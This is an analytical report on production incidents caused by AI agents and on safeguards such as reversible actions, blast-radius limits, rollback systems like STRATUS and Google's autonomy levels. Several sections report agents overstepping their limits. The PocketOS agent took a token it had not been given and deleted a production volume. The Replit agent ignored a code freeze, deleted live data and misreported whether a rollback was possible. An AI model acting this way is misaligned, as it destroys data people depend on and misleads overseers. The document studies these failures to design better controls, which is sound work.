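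Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It searched for another and found a token (a long password for programs) in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The command deleted a volume (a virtual disk) in nine seconds.

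Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that all the data had come back. He explained that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane's original post quotes Cooper's reply to a message Crane sent within ten minutes of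 the deletion, so the 30 minutes must be counted from a later conversation. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

Secondary reports confuse the companies involved. Anthropic supplied the model, Railway supplied the hosting, and Cursor came from a third company. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly calls Anthropic its operator. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found the token on the customer's machine, so it was a Railway token belonging to PocketOS that nobody had given to the agent for this task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says instead that someone allowed the agent to work with production-level access.

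Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could limit a token's permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything, because Railway didn't let customers limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. Railway appears to be right about projects and environments, and Crane about operations, because none of these tokens could be limited to managing domains. Railway did offer finer permissions, but through a separate method designed for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

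Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API, which lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway has since added the delay. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangement, and said PocketOS would never have stored the token if the company had known what it could do.

### A lost season of *The Challenge*

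In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality series *The Challenge* from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season.

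TV4's explanation changed over time, according to The Insider's Russian report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first described a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent, while Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. TV4's own newsroom had at first repeated the AI story, according to Observator News' Romanian report *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

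These statements allow several explanations. An editor may have deleted the wrong folder by hand, or may have told an AI tool to tidy the server. In the second case, the tool didn't act independently, and TV4 could still describe the cause as human. Digital Trends interprets Lindqvist's comments as not ruling out AI, although TV4's final statement does rule it out. Nobody has published server logs, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explains what the agent's job was. The evidence that an agent was involved comes from anonymous sources, and TV4, which denies it, has shown little of its investigation.

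### The "user error" argument

Amazon's defence is the clearest version of an argument that suppliers are likely to use often. Amazon argues that the agent had more access than its task required and could not have done the damage with less. Because the user was responsible for that access, Amazon concludes that the user was at fault and the product was not.

The first step is sound for the three incidents in which an agent certainly took part. Amazon says the engineer's role was broader than expected. Railway says the PocketOS token gave more access than the work required. Masad's decision to separate Replit's databases implies that an agent building a program in development did not need to delete production data.

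The other steps are harder to defend. The second needs evidence that suitable narrower rights existed, and the third depends on what the user could have known. The conclusion also assumes that only one party can be at fault.

### Whether narrower rights would have prevented the loss

The useful question is whether narrower rights would have prevented the loss while still letting the agent do its task, and who could have set them. The task matters because an agent with no access can't delete anything, so restricting rights far enough would prevent every incident.

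Replit's agent could almost certainly have worked on the program during the experiment with permission to change only a development database. But Replit introduced the separation between development and live databases for its customers after the incident. Lemkin may have been able to arrange something similar himself, for instance by keeping the live data on another service, but he would have had to work around the product's normal design.

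Narrower access rights would probably have prevented the AWS interruption too, if the repair didn't require deleting the environment. Amazon controlled the role and could have narrowed its rights. Amazon also makes Kiro, so blaming the user shifts responsibility from a product it sells to one of its own employees.

The PocketOS token is a more complicated case because it may have needed access to production. PocketOS used it to manage domains for its services, which probably included live ones. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume, but it might not have worked for that purpose. If Railway's production tokens could also delete volumes, even the narrowest suitable token would have permitted the same command. Whatever the token's scope, PocketOS could still have prevented this deletion by keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read, such as a password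 manager.

If the finished episodes of *The Challenge* had been read-only, neither a person nor an agent could easily have deleted them, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

### Whether the deployer could have known of the danger

Railway had published the relevant facts before April 2026. Its *Public API Reference* warned in 2025 that a token tied to a user's account could access all of that user's resources. In February 2026, its page on backups stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The documentation for the API command described the deletion as permanent. A careful engineer who read all three would have known that one stolen or misused token could destroy both the data and the backups.

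But each warning was on a different page, and none appeared when PocketOS created the token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Even in June 2026, Railway's *Public API* page recommended the account token, the broadest kind, for personal scripts and local development. A developer who followed that advice would put this token on the kind of machine where a coding agent works.

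Other information from Railway was incomplete. In the forum thread *Project backup*, a customer posting as augmentimpact worried that human error might wipe a project along with its backups. The customer was told that Railway let customers undo deletions for 48 hours. This was true of deletions made through Railway's website, but at that time it did not apply to deletions made through the API. PocketOS could have discovered the danger, but Railway made it easy to miss.

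Lemkin had a more direct warning. If the newsletter's figure is right, he had repeated the prohibition eleven times, which suggests he already doubted whether the agent would obey it. He could have stopped using the agent on a project with live data. It is less clear whether he knew that an agent in development could reach that data, or whether an ordinary customer would expect a product to allow it.

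Amazon was in the best position to know what the engineer's role allowed, since it wrote the permission system, could look up the role, and has run cloud services for about two decades. Its statement that the permissions were broader than "expected" means that either nobody had compared them with what the engineer needed, or someone had and made a mistake. Either would be an operating fault, and Amazon's account is convincing on this point.

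Mastiff could have found out whether its backup worked by trying to restore a file from it. Whether it ever did so isn't public.

### Whether a competent human would have done the same

Amazon says that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true, but it shows only that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. A more useful test of the agent is whether a competent person would have done so.

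Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error, but the agent actually made it. That is a fair reply to Amazon, but one incident doesn't give an error rate for agents or for people. Suppose an engineer with overly broad permissions misuses them once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same permissions misuses them once in 500. Over 1,000 repairs, we would expect 0.1 accidents with the engineer and 2 with the agent. None of these accidents could happen without the overly broad permissions, but using the agent would still make them 20 times as frequent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published reply contains no figures.

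Kiro's action may have been reasonable. Engineers do delete and recreate cloud environments when they have stored instructions for rebuilding them, because a fresh copy can be easier to trust than a repaired one. A competent engineer would normally check first that no customers were using the environment. Without Amazon's internal report, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro had information about customer use, whether an engineer saw the plan, or why the recovery took so long.

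The answer is clearer for the other two agents. A competent programmer would not delete a live database during a freeze, and would try a rollback before declaring it impossible. A competent engineer with a staging problem would not search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete a volume without checking what the volume contained.

People do sometimes make part of the PocketOS mistake. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before that incident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) explained that two volumes were in conflict and they had meant to delete the spare one. They didn't say whether an AI tool was involved. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, whereas the website delayed deletion.

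That accident supports the view that Railway's API was dangerous for anybody, but it does not excuse the Cursor agent. The customer owned the account, had decided to delete a volume and confused two similar disks. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and it used a credential that PocketOS had created for another purpose.

### Separating the faults

For these incidents, a product fault is one the supplier could have corrected for all its customers, and an operating fault is one the deployer could have corrected in its own arrangements. Neither term implies legal liability.

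| Incident | Product fault | Operating fault | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could delete live data from development, ignored the freeze and gave false information about the rollback | Lemkin relied on repeated instructions to protect live data | How easily he could have separated the databases himself |
| Kiro | Possibly the choice to delete an environment in use | The engineer's role was too broad, and production access did not require peer review | What the task was, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
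| PocketOS | The agent deleted a volume without checking it; Railway's API had no delay and its token process hid the scope | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere | How to divide the agent's fault between Cursor and Anthropic |
| *The Challenge* | None established | Mastiff's backup failed | Whether an agent took part, and who or what deleted the episodes |

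The PocketOS incident is the best example of both kinds of fault. If the agent had asked before using the token, or had no access to it, the volume would not have been deleted. If Railway's API had delayed the deletion, or if PocketOS had kept a recent backup with another company, the business could have recovered within hours. Each party can truthfully say that the others could have limited the damage, but this does not clear any of them.

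Fault is hard to divide between Cursor and Anthropic because the agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the software around it. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both prohibited destructive actions. He also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can block dangerous commands, but his account doesn't establish whether that feature was on or was designed to recognise a command to Railway. Cursor is at fault for the guardrail failure if the feature was on and missed the command, but PocketOS may share that fault if it was off.

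### What depends on the label

The companies involved tended to fix whatever they had blamed. Amazon attributed its interruption to access controls and introduced peer review for production access. This should help with careless engineers as well as agents, but it doesn't make Kiro less likely to propose deleting an environment. A company that blamed only the agent might replace the model and leave the role's excessive permissions in place for the next one. Railway's response was better than its chief executive's remark about a rogue AI would suggest, because the company also changed its own API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the change as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". The change would also have helped the customer who confused two disks.

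The label can also affect who pays. Masad accepted responsibility and offered a refund, which cost Replit little. Crane consulted lawyers while he still believed the data was gone. In a contract dispute, it would matter whether PocketOS had granted the agent a powerful token, as Cooper put it, or the agent had taken one it found. In Sweden, TV4 found human error, which places the fault with Mastiff, the company it had hired. If an outside supplier's agent did delete the episodes, that finding would also make it harder for Mastiff to recover any of its losses from the supplier.

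Labels also determine which incidents other companies hear about. A researcher who accepts Amazon's description would leave the AWS interruption out of a count of agent failures. Accepting Aftonbladet's description would mean including *The Challenge*, perhaps wrongly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has a more useful entry for PocketOS, which names Cursor and Claude and lists Railway's API among the systems involved, so readers can find the case without first deciding who was to blame.

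Railway could have learned from the accident on 13 April. Its employee explained the missing delay accurately, but treated it as documented behaviour and the deletion as the customer's mistake. The forum's software later marked the case as solved, although the thread records no recovery. If Railway had treated that deletion as evidence of a fault in its API and added the delay within the next eleven days, PocketOS could have undone its own deletion.

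## Reversible actions and limits on damage

Railway's new delay gives the owner time to undo a deletion, though it doesn't make an agent less likely to delete the wrong volume. A business can also limit damage by restricting how much one action can affect, for example by letting an agent change only one server at a time. Both methods work even if nobody can predict or explain the agent's mistake.

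### What it means to undo an action

An action is reversible to the extent that the business can restore the state before it. A complete description of its reversibility includes which state can be restored, what the restoration costs, how soon it must start, how long it takes, and which effects outside the system remain.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They use these requirements to sort agents' actions into five classes:

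| Class | Condition | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the current release number |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Renting a server that it can cancel for a fixed fee |
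| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access and availability | Taking the payment service offline |
| R4, irreversible | Information has reached outsiders, or nobody can recover or compensate for what was lost | Publishing a customer's address |

By default, their software asks for a person's approval before any action in R2 to R4. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use and put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These labels are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 kept their draft label and 67 were rated less reversible. The scheme's questions about a tool are therefore more useful than its existing labels.

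Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept that change, but when both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In their test of Git, a program that records versions of code, another contributor added a change after the agent's. The usual undo command then removed that contributor's change from the current version history and left the agent's in place.

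### Blast radius

The blast radius of an action is the most damage it can do if it is wrong. It depends on what the agent's credentials permit and on what relies on the target. A business can measure it in servers, records, customers or money. An agent that can restart only one of the retailer's 50 servers at a time puts about 2% of capacity at risk with each restart.

Blast radius and reversibility vary independently. A bad setting on all 50 servers has a large blast radius even if the retailer can correct it in a minute. Nobody can undo an email that reveals one customer's address to one stranger, though its blast radius is small.

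### Four test cases

If the retailer's agent emails customers to say that their orders have been cancelled, it can delete the message from the retailer's sent folder, but the customers still have it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class a message to outsiders as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that change course during a task, classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The right class depends on the email's content. A correction is probably enough if the email gave the wrong opening hours, but not if it disclosed another customer's address. The blast radius is the number of recipients, so the retailer could limit it by capping how many people the agent can email in a day.

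Restarting a server usually restores its earlier state within minutes, but it doesn't reverse the payments the server was processing. The bank may have taken a customer's money before the server recorded the order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, treats payments as outside effects that an agent can't undo by restoring its own state. It also warns that repeating steps after a restart can duplicate those effects. The retailer has to compare its records with the bank's and then complete or refund each interrupted payment.

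A restart can interrupt more work during an outage than in normal operation. Suppose each of 50 servers receives one payment a second. When a payment takes one second, each server has about one in progress, so restarting all the servers interrupts about 50 payments. If an outage slows payments to ten seconds each, the same restart interrupts about 500. It is safer to stop sending new payments to a server and let it finish its current ones before restarting it. Agents often choose restarts. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated cloud failures. Commands of the type that restarts programs made up 29–40% of the changes by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

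A read-only database query changes no data, so there is nothing to restore. But searching five years of a retailer's orders can slow the database so much that payments time out. Stopping the query lets the database recover but doesn't bring back the lost sales. The slowdown can affect every service that shares the database, even though the agent's credentials don't let it change records. The label "read-only" may also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for a read, isn't necessarily harmless, because it may call functions with other effects. The retailer can set a time limit for each query or give the agent a separate copy of the database to search.

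If the agent deletes a table that has a 30-day recovery period, the retailer can restore it only if somebody notices the loss within those 30 days. A missing order table stops the shop within seconds, but staff may open a table of tax records only once every 90 days. If the agent deletes the tax table on a random day, the chance that anyone opens it in time is one in three. Even a quick recovery of the order table does not bring back the sales lost while it was missing.

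### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, try to repair it and undo repairs that make it worse. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system. The agents work on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers.

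The group's safety rule, called transactional no-regression, is that a completed repair attempt must never leave the system in a worse state than before. To apply it, STRATUS calculates how severe the failure is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy servers

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the whole system is unavailable, the severity is infinite. The repair agent works in transactions, which are groups of at most 20 commands:

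1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It calculates the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If the severity is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The rule allows severity to rise temporarily because many repairs involve a short interruption. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent stops a program, installs a new version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the program is down and then falls to 11, so the agent keeps the change. In another example, the new version is faulty. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

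The proof is by induction. Let b be the severity when STRATUS first detects the failure. Each transaction either ends with a severity no higher than when it began or returns the system to its starting state, and reading data does not change the severity. So if the severity is at most b before a step, it is at most b afterwards. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo agent restores the recorded state exactly. The limit of 20 commands is also a stated assumption of the rule, but its purpose is to keep each attempt short and simple.

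The undo agent uses a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. Before each change, STRATUS adds the current state of whatever it is about to change. If the repair agent raises a time limit from 5 seconds to 10 and then to 30, the undo agent restores 10 and then 5. The opposite order would leave the limit at 10 seconds instead of 5. Kubernetes makes undoing changes easier because engineers describe the arrangement they want and the software works towards it, so restoring an old description also restores the old arrangement.

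STRATUS rejects commands it has no way to undo. It blocks commands that delete a namespace, a section of a Kubernetes system that can contain many programs, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

### Where the guarantee stops

The rule hides a temporary rise in severity from the other agents, but customers can still be affected. If severity reaches 30 before the undo agent acts, payments may fail, and restoring the program does not complete those payments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outside interactions and data inside applications may need more than a simple undo.

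STRATUS's rule that only one agent makes changes at a time applies to its own agents, not to people. If a human engineer corrected a setting during a transaction, the undo agent could erase the correction, just as restoring a saved file erased the other person's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's test. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem: when agents work at the same time, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. The proof also assumes that reading is harmless. A diagnosis agent that overloads a database with a query could raise the severity without starting a transaction, so the undo agent would have nothing to reverse.

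The severity score can also miss damage. Suppose the retailer's agent switches off a slow fraud check. Payments speed up, the alerts clear and the severity falls, so the rule keeps the change while criminals start using stolen cards. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes failures of this kind, in which a service seems healthy but has relaxed its policies or repeated an outside action. To catch them, the retailer would have to include other measures in the score, such as the number of fraud checks per payment.

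*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because engineers can examine its rollback only after the action has run. It proposes working out the undo steps in advance and scoring how reversible the action is. An engineer could then reject an action with a poor recovery plan before it did any damage. But the plan can fail if the system changes before anyone uses it.

### How well STRATUS performed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. On ITBench it repaired 9 of 18, or 50%, while the benchmark's own agent succeeded 9.2% of the time.

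The researchers removed parts of the system to measure how much the undo mechanism contributed. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired only 2 of the 13 failures with a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry but not undo earlier attempts. This is good evidence that failed repairs had left the simulated systems harder to fix. On ITBench, however, it repaired 9 failures with or without undo. In 8 of the ITBench problems, restarting the failed programs was enough to clear the fault, but a restart would not fix a lasting misconfiguration.

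Repeated attempts also take time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes on each AIOpsLab repair problem, compared with 3.7 minutes for the next best agent. A complete outage that lasted 13.5 minutes would use almost a third of the retailer's monthly allowance of 43.2 minutes.

Newer results are mixed. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STRATUS, tested it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5% of the failures in SREGym, the highest rate in the test, which they credit to its ability to undo and retry. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances of the kind that happen in production, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed about the same at 76.3%. Undo can remove the effects of a wrong repair, but the agent still has to find the right one.

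None of these percentages measures how much damage the agents did along the way. Undo is also still rare in agent research; only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* analysed included any rollback mechanism. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, reports that evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

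### A network-operations system in production

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a live network at "a major cloud provider" with millions of customers. Malik works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. One agent classifies each incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result.

The design rests on four principles: least privilege, a bounded blast radius, reversibility, and authority that grows as an agent's record improves. An agent can work only on its assigned devices, such as those in one data centre. Before an action, the system works out which customers a failure would affect, whether spare equipment could take over, and whether other ongoing work could worsen the effects. If the predicted blast radius exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and alerts a person.

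The system also limits how often agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. These limits matter because an agent can repeat a small mistake many times. An agent that wrongly restarted one of the retailer's servers every second would reach all 50 in under a minute. If it were limited to one restart every five minutes, an engineer who responded to an alert five minutes after the first restart would find at most two servers restarted. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want limits like these built into the tools themselves, so that no caller, human or AI, can take down production alone.

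Malik's system saves a device's configuration before making a change, then monitors the device for a set period and restores the saved configuration if the checks fail. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood types of failure without human help, and that repairs which used to take hours now take minutes. He also reports that the agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers, and that there were no critical incidents and no actions that exceeded their predicted blast radius.

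These results are encouraging, but they are Malik's own, and he doesn't say how many repairs they cover, which matters for a claim of zero incidents. After 300 repairs without a critical incident, the true rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, while after 30,000 the upper limit would be 0.01%. The system also leaves new and unusual failures to people, so its success rate excludes the incidents in which an agent is most likely to be wrong.

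### Dry runs, staged rollouts, backups and delayed deletion

A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. It can catch commands that have the wrong target or affect too much, such as the discount-code clean-up that would delete 40,000 rows instead of 200. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every system that agents use to support dry runs, so that people and safety software can predict the blast radius. STRATUS, from Chen and colleagues, uses the Kubernetes dry run where possible. Kubernetes processes the command and returns the result without saving it. A dry run can show that a new setting is valid, but not that the program will work with it under real traffic.

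A staged rollout limits the damage from changes that pass their tests but fail in service. The retailer might install a release on one server, then five, then all 50, and stop if errors increase. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and caused $5.4 billion in losses, according to the computer scientist Tianyin Xu, cited in a University of Illinois article (Smith, 2025). If someone stopped a similar rollout after the fault had reached only 1% of those machines, it would crash 85,000.

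Staged rollouts are less useful against slow faults. An error in refunds may not appear until customers return their goods two weeks later. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect the usual waiting periods between stages to delay releases as software development gets faster. They want automated checks to make evaluating a release faster, but such checks can't detect errors in refunds that customers haven't requested yet.

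A separately held backup protects against an action that destroys both the data and the nearest copy, as happened at PocketOS. It needs its own location and credentials, and it has to go back to before the damage began. If an agent has been corrupting a retailer's orders for ten days and the retailer keeps only a week of backups, every copy contains errors.

Delayed deletion helps with a simpler failure, where someone deletes the wrong thing and soon realises it. The system hides the data at once but keeps it for a set period, so recovery is quick and includes everything up to the moment of deletion. The agent must not be able to shorten the period or empty the recovery area, and the delay must apply to every way of deleting the data. The retailer still needs a backup, because delayed deletion doesn't help if a disk fails or an agent overwrites good records with bad ones.

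### When a rollback undoes too much

A rollback can remove good changes along with the faulty one, as with the refund correction in the payment example. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the pull requests programmers use to submit changes. The problem matters more now that organisations aim to use AI to write up to four times as much code.

Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 2% chance of being one that the retailer can't safely remove. If 10 changes separate the faulty release from the last good one and one of them caused the fault, the chance that the other 9 include a change the retailer can't safely remove is about 17%. With 40 changes, the chance that the other 39 include one rises to about 55%.

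Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is feature flags, which are switches that turn off part of a program while the rest keeps running. If a new discount calculation is slowing down payments, the retailer can turn it off and keep that day's security patches. The other is to fix forward, which means correcting the fault with a new change that they want AI to write and install automatically.

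Feature flags are the safer choice, but they work only if a programmer added the right switch before the fault appeared and the old code behind it still works with the current database. Fixing forward can handle faults that nobody prepared for, but it puts new code into production during an outage, possibly code from the same kind of model that wrote the fault. The white paper presents both methods as requirements for Google's engineers but gives no success rates. A rollback still seems the better first choice when few changes have followed the faulty one and someone has checked what it would remove.

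### Comparing the cost of errors

In this invented example, an agent makes configuration changes and deletes old data. A configuration change is wrong 1% of the time and costs $500 when wrong. A deletion is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but a wrong deletion costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of losing another $5 million. The expected costs per action are:

Configuration change: 1% × $500 = $5

Deletion: 0.1% × ($200,000 + 5% × $5,000,000) = 0.1% × $450,000 = $450

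The deletion goes wrong a tenth as often, but its expected cost is 90 times as high. A business that looked only at error rates would supervise the deletion less closely than the other action, when it should do the reverse.

The $450 is an average, and no actual deletion costs $450. If the business makes 100 deletions a year, its expected loss is $45,000, but in about nine years out of ten it loses nothing. In roughly one year out of 200 it suffers the $5 million loss, which could bankrupt it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that expected performance is a weak guide when rare events can dominate the total cost, and that designers should also test automated decisions against the worst plausible conditions. Here, the test is whether the business could survive the $5 million loss.

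The probabilities may also be wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate for deletions is below 0.1%, the business would need about 3,000 deletions in a row without an error. The 5% chance of the larger loss is even harder to estimate, because the business would need to observe many wrong deletions. If that chance were actually 20%, the expected cost per deletion would rise from $450 to $1,200.

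The $500 limit on a bad configuration change is also doubtful, as the CrowdStrike incident shows. If one configuration change in 10,000 caused a $5 million loss, the expected cost of a change would rise by $500 to $505, more than that of a deletion.

Costs per action also leave out how often the agent acts. With the original figures, 1,000 configuration changes a day would cost an expected $1.8 million a year, while one deletion a week would cost $23,400. The errors may also not be independent. An agent that misunderstands how the company names its databases may delete 30 of them in one night, before anyone discovers the first mistake.

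A rough estimate can help a business decide what to improve. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's deletions is wrong and each wrong deletion costs an average of $450,000, so the expected cost per deletion is $450. If delayed deletion lets staff reverse nine out of ten wrong deletions at a cost of $1,000 each, the expected cost falls to about $46. To achieve the same reduction through accuracy alone, the agent would have to make about a tenth as many errors, and the business would need about 30,000 deletions without an error to confirm the lower error rate. But the business can test delayed deletion by deleting a practice table and restoring it.

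## Autonomy levels and the evidence for raising them

An autonomy level sets out how an agent and people divide the work of monitoring a system, deciding what to do, approving it and carrying it out. The acceptable level depends on the kind of action and the situation, so a single agent may need several levels. For example, a retailer that can restore any deleted table for 30 days may reasonably let an agent delete old data without asking, but that doesn't justify letting the same agent freely change how the shop calculates refunds.

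Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means sending no more traffic to one group of servers. The risk is usually low because other groups can take over the work. But during a regional peak, those groups may have no spare capacity, and the same command could overload them. Google therefore assesses each action an agent proposes against current conditions, including releases in progress, the remaining error budget, other open incidents and the time of day.

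The retailer's payment agent could likewise restart a server without asking on a quiet night but should ask first during a sale. Giving each agent a single autonomy level would be easier to administer than setting levels by action and situation. With 40 kinds of action and five situations, somebody has to maintain 200 settings, and one wrong entry could let the agent delete live data. The retailer can avoid most of this work by sorting actions into a few groups, such as reading, reversible changes to one server, and everything else. The agent should also have to ask an engineer before taking any action nobody has classified.

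### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use a scale from L0 to L4, which divides the work as follows:

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Carrying out the action | Directing a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
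| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Google's table and text divide the functions slightly differently. The table has a "Mitigate" column where the text refers to approval. The text is clearer, because at L2 a person only decides whether to allow the repair, and automation carries it out. The table also assigns monitoring to automation at L0, while the text describes all L0 activities as human work. The table is more realistic here, since most operations teams already rely on software to raise alerts.

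In the slow payment example, the retailer's agent worked at L2, because it carried out the rollback itself but only after the engineer approved it. At L1 the engineer would have done the rollback herself. At L3 the agent would have rolled back at 14:06 without waiting for approval, and perhaps notified her. At L4 it could also have handled an incident that no written procedure covers, trying other remedies until payments were stable.

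Google sets conditions for each increase in autonomy. L1 requires little more than useful tools for investigation. L2 requires confidence that the agent's proposals are right and a safe way to carry them out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move to L3 critical because, at that level, nobody checks an action before it takes effect. They want stronger evidence where an unsupervised mistake would do more harm.

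The move to L4 is harder to justify. An agent at L4 should be able to resolve incidents that simple procedures don't cover, but Google wants agents to reach L4 only in specific, well-bounded scenarios. Few incidents seem likely to be both unfamiliar and well bounded. An agent also can't have a record of success in a situation that has never occurred.

### How AI Operator moves between levels

AI Operator, Google's first responder to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. The right level is unclear when a minor incident might call for a critical operation, such as draining a whole cell to clear a minor alert. Requiring approval would be the cautious choice in such cases.

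AI Operator can't run commands on production systems directly. It sends its plan to a separate execution layer, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call both the Actuation Agent and Actus. The layer handles each request in four steps:

1. It gives AI Operator a list of available tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, and turns the agent's request into an exact plan.
2. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions at the same time.
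3. It assesses the current risk. If AI Operator has asked to act at L3 but the risk is elevated or production looks abnormal, the layer lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval.
4. It carries out the action and keeps checking whether it has worked.

This arrangement is safer than letting the agent choose its own level, because a model that has misunderstood an incident is likely to misjudge the risk as well. But the protection works only if the execution layer detects the danger. If the retailer's nightly backup has failed, for example, a layer that doesn't check backups will treat a deletion as no riskier than it was the day before.

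Google's staff also have "Red Button" controls that let them pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. Agents without L3 permission can still investigate and propose repairs. Pausing all actions in progress is more drastic and could leave a change half finished. A business that copies these controls should make sure they work when its network or login system is down, since that may be when it needs them.

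According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents. They don't report how many of those runs were at L3, how often the agent chose a wrong action or how often the execution layer lowered a request. They show one run in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. Another model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report. These are Google's accounts of its own system, so they are better evidence of how the controls work than of how safe the agent is.

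### Other ways to divide authority

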